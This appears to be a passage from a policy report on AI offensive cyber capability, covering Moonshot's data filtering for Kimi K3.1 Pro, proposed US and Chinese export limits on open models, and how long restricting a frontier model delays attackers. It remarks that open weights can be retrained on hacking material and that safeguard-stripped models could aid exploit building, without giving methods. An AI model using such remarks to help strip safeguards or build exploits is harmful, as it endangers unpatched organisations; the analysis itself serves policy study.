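Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The company said it had removed material about hacking from the training data because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

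The precautions removed about 10 points of the model's nearly 58-point gain, leaving more than four fifths of the improvement. The 81% comes from a different test than ExploitBench, so it isn't comparable with Kimi K3's 32% there.

Removing the hacking data probably had a limited effect because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot AI wanted to keep. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added. If so, filtering the added data could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on hacking material.

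Moonshot's promise is weaker than it sounds, because a company that trails the best closed models by several months can publish almost everything it builds without extending the frontier. Still, the decision lost Moonshot security customers that a higher score would have attracted, and it shows that a Chinese developer will voluntarily hold back some ability.

### Restrictions on the fallback

The open-weight fallback depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models and on other governments allowing people to use them. By mid-July the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and other companies responded with a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The leading closed-model developers didn't sign it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries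 to store lawfully obtained weights themselves, because a government can shut a download site as easily as an online service.

China may also restrict what its companies share. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires permission. The proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malware, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper linked to the Chinese state.

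AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's proposal covers models containing restricted technology when companies install them abroad, but exempts online access through programming interfaces. The American order in June did nearly the opposite by cutting foreigners off from a model that stayed on American servers. China's approach would keep the technology at home while its companies continue to sell the service. It would also leave foreign customers dependent on a connection that China could later cut.

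China's proposal exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, according to *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. That should protect models whose weights people have already downloaded. It is less clear whether a company would need permission to publish a new model that is very good at finding software flaws, since that technology would not yet be public. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final version by early December.

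The evidence of limits on Chinese staff is weaker. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Its unnamed sources described guidance rather than a formal ban.

### How long a restriction keeps its value

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made it pointless to dispute who should have Mythos. The joint test a month later suggests this was premature. An attacker who needed a complete browser exploit would have gained a great deal from an American model with its safeguards removed, but nothing comparable from Kimi K3.

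On less specialised attacks, the advantage was already only five months. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated network in July, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The AI Security Institute had measured similar lags for other open models, and it describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If the lag holds, open models should match Mythos 5's June 2026 capabilities around the end of the year or shortly afterwards.

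Restricting access to Mythos 5 causes only part of the delay before Chinese developers have a comparable model, because they would need time to train one even if Anthropic sold Mythos 5 to everyone. The restriction mainly slows distillation, and nobody has measured by how much. Stealing the weights would end the delay at once, so a government that relies on restricting a model should probably worry more about the security of the weights than about the nationality of ordinary users.

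The lead is also short compared with the time defenders take to install a patch, which Healey puts at about eight months on average. Even if Mythos 5 found a flaw on its first day and the software's maker fixed it immediately, many users would still be exposed when an open model could find the same flaw. A restriction gives most protection to organisations that patch within weeks. Slower ones, such as the small utilities that Volt Typhoon broke into, would need help installing patches during the lead to benefit much.
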